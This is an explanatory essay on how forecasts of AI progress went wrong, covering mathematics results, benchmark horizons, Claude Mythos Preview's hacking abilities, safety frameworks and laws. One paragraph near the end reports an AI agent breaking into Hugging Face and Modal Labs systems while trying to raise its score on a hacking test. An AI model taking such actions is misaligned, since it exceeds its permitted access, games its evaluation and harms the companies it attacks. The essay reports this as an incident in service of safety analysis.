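The largest forecasting error on record concerns open mathematics problems. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences were surveyed. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000. AI appears to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd reports that by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems.

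Other forecasters did better than the survey, but not well. Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance of happening by December 2027. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035. That question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so the forecasts partly depend on how fast journals work. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the advance. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

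Perhaps no one should have relied much on the date the researchers gave. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes how much such answers depend on the question. In an earlier survey in the same series, researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. Different wordings of the same question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, but even a shift that large would account for only about half of a 28-year error.

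Todd expected AI to solve problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, well before it could produce new ideas. The gap between the two turned out to be small, so a laboratory that dismissed high benchmark scores as mere skill at taking tests would have underestimated what its models could do in research.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than people within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario's numbers with events and found that progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, at which an advance expected in 12 months takes about 18. By July, more data had raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

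The grade depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58 to 66 percent, while treating each one separately gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Progress on coding time horizons slightly exceeded what the group's model implied, but was only 66 percent as fast as shown on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

The scenario's clearest overestimate was on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted that models would reach 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. The AI Digest respondents also overestimated scores on this benchmark. The scenario underestimated revenue, however. Todd notes that it projected $38 billion in annualized revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

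In November 2026 the group found that it had underestimated something more important, how much AI would speed up research. It took METR's report on Anthropic to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, its members had forecast this speedup with a mathematical model, and even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, put the chance of one that large by November at less than 4 percent (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

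This forecast failed when compared with another estimate, that of the overall speedup, which METR thought could reasonably be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The group nevertheless changed its outlook a great deal. All its members now think a system better than an entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of that happening before 2029.

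### Do benchmarks overstate real work?

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that forecasts like these rest on a poor measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presented data on how the company's researchers use AI agents, and Google released some figures of its own. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with time horizons estimated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on September 1, Naam's reconstruction of the benchmark trend gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

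Some of the 133-fold gap probably comes from the reconstruction. METR had measured about 3.1 hours in early May. At one doubling every four months, it would have reached about 6 hours by September 1, which is 30 times OpenAI's figure. Reaching 26.7 hours by then would have taken three doublings in under four months.

The two sides also measure time differently. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it designs its tasks to be self-contained and compares the models with people who have little or no background on the project, such as a new hire. An OpenAI researcher already knows the code, so a job that takes a newcomer two hours might take the researcher 20 minutes. The same job would then count as six times longer on METR's scale.

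Bad requests also make high success rates harder to reach. If 15 percent of the jobs that researchers hand over are impossible as described, agents must complete 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall, and they may manage that only on very short jobs. Agents look much better when the required success rate is lower. They finished 46 percent of the research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

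Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This gap is harder to dismiss, though people tend to give agents more difficult work as the agents improve. In an earlier *Research acceleration* post (September 2026), OpenAI said its agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often.

METR's newer tests support part of the objection. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the time horizon measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving exponentially at some work but remained weaker at work that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue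 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Naam is therefore right that a benchmark horizon of several hours does not mean an agent can reliably do several hours of ordinary research. The objection is weaker for work whose results a computer can check, as the mathematics results show. Low reliability is also only limited reassurance about misuse, because an attacker who can try repeatedly does not need an 80 percent success rate. An attacker with a 20 percent chance of success on each independent attempt has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

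The objection also applies to some company goals. OpenAI said in September that it had met its target of an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, its agents were failing more than half of the delegated tasks that take a few hours. Both can be true if the intern does well only on carefully specified work, but OpenAI both set the target and judged whether it had been met.

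### Who erred most, and on what

Forecasts of a score on a fixed date are the fairest to count, because they can be checked on that date whether progress is fast or slow. Steinhardt's four forecasts for June 2022 and the AI Digest survey's five benchmark forecasts are of this kind. AI did better than forecast on five of the nine, about as forecast on two, and worse on two.

The record is more lopsided for forecasts of when something will happen, because a milestone can arrive early at any time but can't be called late until its forecast date has passed. In 2026 it is already clear that 2054 was too late a forecast for solving a famous mathematics problem, but nobody can yet tell which milestones expected in 2040 will come late. The errors below therefore show how far off forecasts can be, but not how often they are too early or too late.

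| Who forecast, and when | What they expected | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind forecasters, 2021 | over 50% on MATH by June 2025 | 50.3% in June 2022 | about 3 years early |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | a famous mathematics problem solved about 2054 | an apparent solution in September 2026 | about 28 years early |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 80.9% at the end of 2025 | more than 6 months late |
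| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | OpenAI worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | 4 months late |
| Todd, August 2025 | 97% on FrontierMath in 2030 | 94% in September 2026 | over 3 years early |
| Public members of LEAP, spring 2026 | an 80% time horizon of 3 hours by December 2026 | May 2026 | over 7 months early |

Todd compared forecasts with AI progress over the past 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Superforecasters may since have caught up with the experts. On the LEAP panel in spring 2026, the superforecasters' median date for an 8-hour horizon at 80 percent success was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median.

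Forecasts were least accurate for mathematics, and revenue exceeded the forecasts of nearly every group. Forecasters have done better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected little effect on output or employment by now. AI has also progressed slowly at work that depends on judgment and on dealing with other people. In January, Cotra gave AI agents a 20 percent chance of being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests by the end of 2026, and in August they were still far from being able to do so.

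## How surprises leave laboratories and governments unprepared

AI has tended to beat forecasts on tasks where a program can check the result. Hacking is one of these tasks, because an attempt to break into a computer system either works or fails. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public.

### Claude Mythos Preview

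An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then exploit it to make the software do something its owner never allowed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats these as separate skills. It measures exploitation by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single score and plotting it over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. On that trend, models would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, so an organization that had timed its defenses for that date had about seven months less to prepare than it expected.

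It is less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million worth of free use at the time, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much use. Epoch AI thinks the model was more useful in practice mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and better identified which flaws were serious, which saves people time.

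*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, in the British government's AI Security Institute's (AISI) own tests, the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. This is another example of the all-or-nothing effect, since the average number of steps completed rose less dramatically, from 16 for the next best model to 22.

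The simulated network was an easy target because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The tests may have understated the model's abilities, because its results kept improving up to the largest computing budget AISI allowed. The model at first failed a second simulation, but Epoch AI notes that AISI later recorded three complete successes in ten attempts with the version Anthropic had released to its partners.

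Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic let those partners, a selected group of organizations, use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, so the restricted release gave defenders a head start of about nine weeks over the general public. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

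Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. Part of the disagreement came from how people compared the models. Some used an early version of Mythos Preview, much weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received, and others relied on benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

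The podcast host Rob Wiblin, whom one critic accused of alarmism, argues in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that the response should depend on what models can do and where the trend is heading, even if critics are right about the size of the jump from earlier models to Mythos. If GPT-5.5 is as capable as Mythos, two companies have the ability instead of one, and it is spreading faster. Mozilla fixed 25 security flaws in its Firefox browser in January and 423 in April, which mattered to Firefox users whichever model deserved the credit. Wiblin did withdraw his earlier claim that Mythos could break into almost any computer on Earth, since iPhones, for example, are very hard to attack.

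A steady trend can therefore cross a dangerous level before anyone is ready. It gives more warning than a jump, but only to people who follow it. Many of the forecasters who underestimated hacking scores for 2025 had not extended the existing trend, and Wiblin suspects that people were still paying too little attention in early 2026.

### Tests that run out of hard tasks

Tracking a trend in AI abilities requires tests that the newest models cannot yet pass. Kinniment and colleagues reported on November 20, 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The tasks behind METR's original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Few tasks were longer, and Cotra explains that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of timing someone.

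Evaluators learn little from a test when a model passes nearly all of it. Suppose one model can do 97 percent of tasks of a certain kind and another can do 99 percent. The weaker model fails three times as often, but on a test with 40 such tasks, their scores would differ by less than one task on average. Evaluators would learn that both models were above a certain level but not how far above, which a laboratory needs to know to decide how strong its safeguards must be.

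The longer tasks that METR added in this update will help for a while. If time horizons keep doubling about every four months, as they have recently, models will manage tasks eight times as long in about a year. Replacing the tasks is slow because timing a person on a two-week job takes two weeks. METR also has a small staff and warns that it may publish a model's measurement some time after release or skip the model.

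METR also added open-ended tasks, which stay useful longer but are harder to grade. For example, METR's own researchers had to score the tests that models designed. In another task, the models judged philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. AISI also needs harder tests, because its simulated networks will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It plans to build versions with active monitoring and defenses.

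### Company rules and the training delay

AI developers use such measurements to decide when to apply their *safety frameworks*, which are published rules about which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Since July 2026, Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has included a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra explains that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models to improve at twice the fastest rate the company had sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI's automation of research must be a plausible cause, as opposed to more computing power or other resources.

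At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a US company files before going public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment the same week and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

The evidence does not settle which of them is right. METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and its range runs from about 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, as Mowshowitz notes. Anthropic's redactions included METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. Even with a numerical threshold, the company has to use its own judgment about whether it has crossed it when the measurement is this uncertain. The word "expect" in the rule does at least let Anthropic act before the measurements are conclusive.

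In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that the company wanted to improve the security around the model's weights (its trained parameters, which a thief could copy) and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

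Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, and later models can use what they learn. So although the security team gets six more weeks before this model exists, it may gain only a few days before a later, more dangerous one does.

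Anthropic is also trying a 14-day waiting period before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects more from this because it slows how each model helps build the next. If Anthropic kept to it, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

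The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from the AI Futures Project, whose forecast of how much AI would speed up research had failed within the previous three months. The comparison between the two measures is more believable than either estimate.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay can erase much of a company's lead while barely changing when someone builds a dangerous model. In September, after earlier temporary slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought companies had not yet used the extra time for serious preventive controls.

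Anthropic has said a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories joined in and could prove they had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the company really wanted a pause. The November delay is some evidence against his view, though six weeks is a short time to judge by.

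### Laws that take effect later

Laws could bind every company at once, but they take longer. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, almost nine months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the same time. But its most novel requirement, annual independent audits, does not begin until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

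In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow from three hours to almost 70 in that time.

Some of this delay is unavoidable, since a new regulator has to hire staff and develop tests. The harm it does depends on what the law requires. A duty to report incidents within 72 hours works for whatever models exist when it takes effect, but a list of dangerous capabilities drawn up 18 months earlier could already be out of date by then. Limits on the growth of capabilities would not go out of date in the same way, but regulators could enforce them only with tests that still distinguish between the best models.

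### Weaknesses in cryptography

In a more recent case, the US government heard about a capability before the public did. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5 that each company's tests of its unreleased models had independently exposed mathematical weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods used online. These weaknesses are as old as the methods themselves. The companies had promptly told the government and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public.

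Official warnings issued three days earlier could have led organizations to opposite conclusions about how urgently to act. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

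Cryptographers had already developed post-quantum standards to protect data from future quantum computers. These standards rely on different mathematics that does not have the same weaknesses. Most of the time still needed is for installing them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their systems several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Organizations with older equipment and fewer engineers will probably take longer.

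Because the companies have not said when they made the discoveries, outsiders cannot tell how much time the government had to prepare, or how much officials used. Defenders can still act without the details, because the recommended fix is to adopt the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI also note that laboratories outside the United States are doing research, so others may find the same weaknesses.

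### Which remedies need a good forecast

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2023 that companies make a positive case for safety before training begins, including predictions of what the new system will be able to do and plans for monitoring, release and security. Of their remedies, this one depends most on accurate forecasts, because the plans will be too weak if the predictions are too low. A laboratory that had relied on the trend in hacking scores would have been seven months behind when Mythos Preview arrived. It could have reduced the error by planning for the high end of its forecast and deciding beforehand what to do if the finished model did better still.

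Staged release, in which a developer starts with a few users and widens access as it fixes problems, depends much less on forecasting. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview after seeing what the model could do. But staged release offers no protection before release begins, when someone might steal the model or the model might cause harm during a test.

The second danger became real in the summer of 2026, when an AI agent broke into the systems of two technology companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a hacking test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend written response plans for such incidents, with steps to follow and a role for each person. An organization can write such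 a plan without knowing when an incident will happen, as long as it has some idea of what might go wrong.

They also recommend several layers of defense, so that one layer stops what another misses. Suppose three layers each miss one attack in ten. If they fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets through all three. But if the same unexpected ability defeats every layer at once, as many as one in ten could get through. Layers therefore protect best against surprise when they work in different ways. A filter on users' requests and a second AI model that watches for misuse might both fail against a new trick with language, but a rule that keeps the first model off the internet would still work.

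The last group of remedies comes from high reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run dangerous systems with few accidents. Their staff report mistakes, study near misses, rehearse for surprises and watch for new risks. Only the last of these habits involves much forecasting. Hendrycks and colleagues caution that these habits are not enough for AI. Outside scrutiny can add to them. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators from outside the company, who have roughly the same access as employees.

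None of this helps if managers ignore what they learn. The 2023 paper includes a fictional story about an AI company whose chief risk officer warns that its next model could make hacking much easier. The other executives reply that the existing safeguards work well enough, and the company releases the model. Police later arrest an inexperienced hacker who used it to get surprisingly far into a bank's network. The company blocks that kind of help and prepares a larger model. The risk officer asks for a delay, is overruled again and resigns. Terrorists eventually use the new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

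The danger in this story would surprise outsiders, but it should not have surprised the company. Its risk officer had correctly forecast it twice but lacked the power to stop the release, so a more accurate forecast would not have changed the outcome. The company needed two safeguards that the paper recommends, a risk officer whose approval was required for release and an audit team that reported to the board. Written predictions would also help, because investigators could later check whether the company had failed to foresee a danger or had foreseen it and gone ahead.

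### Preparing without a date

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that changes in people and organizations, more than capabilities, will set the pace of AI's effects. They call society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defense against AI risks. After the breach, Altman similarly said that companies might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

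Much of the work of preparing for AI-enabled hacking is ordinary security practice. AISI advises organizations to install security updates regularly, control who has access to their systems and keep thorough logs. These measures also help against human attackers, so they are useful even if AI progresses more slowly than expected. Building resilience takes time, as the switch to new cryptography shows, but an organization can begin without knowing which model will come next or when.

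The example of the software library curl suggests that earlier security work can leave few flaws for a new AI model to find. Curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly run several AI tools over the code before Project Glasswing began. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.
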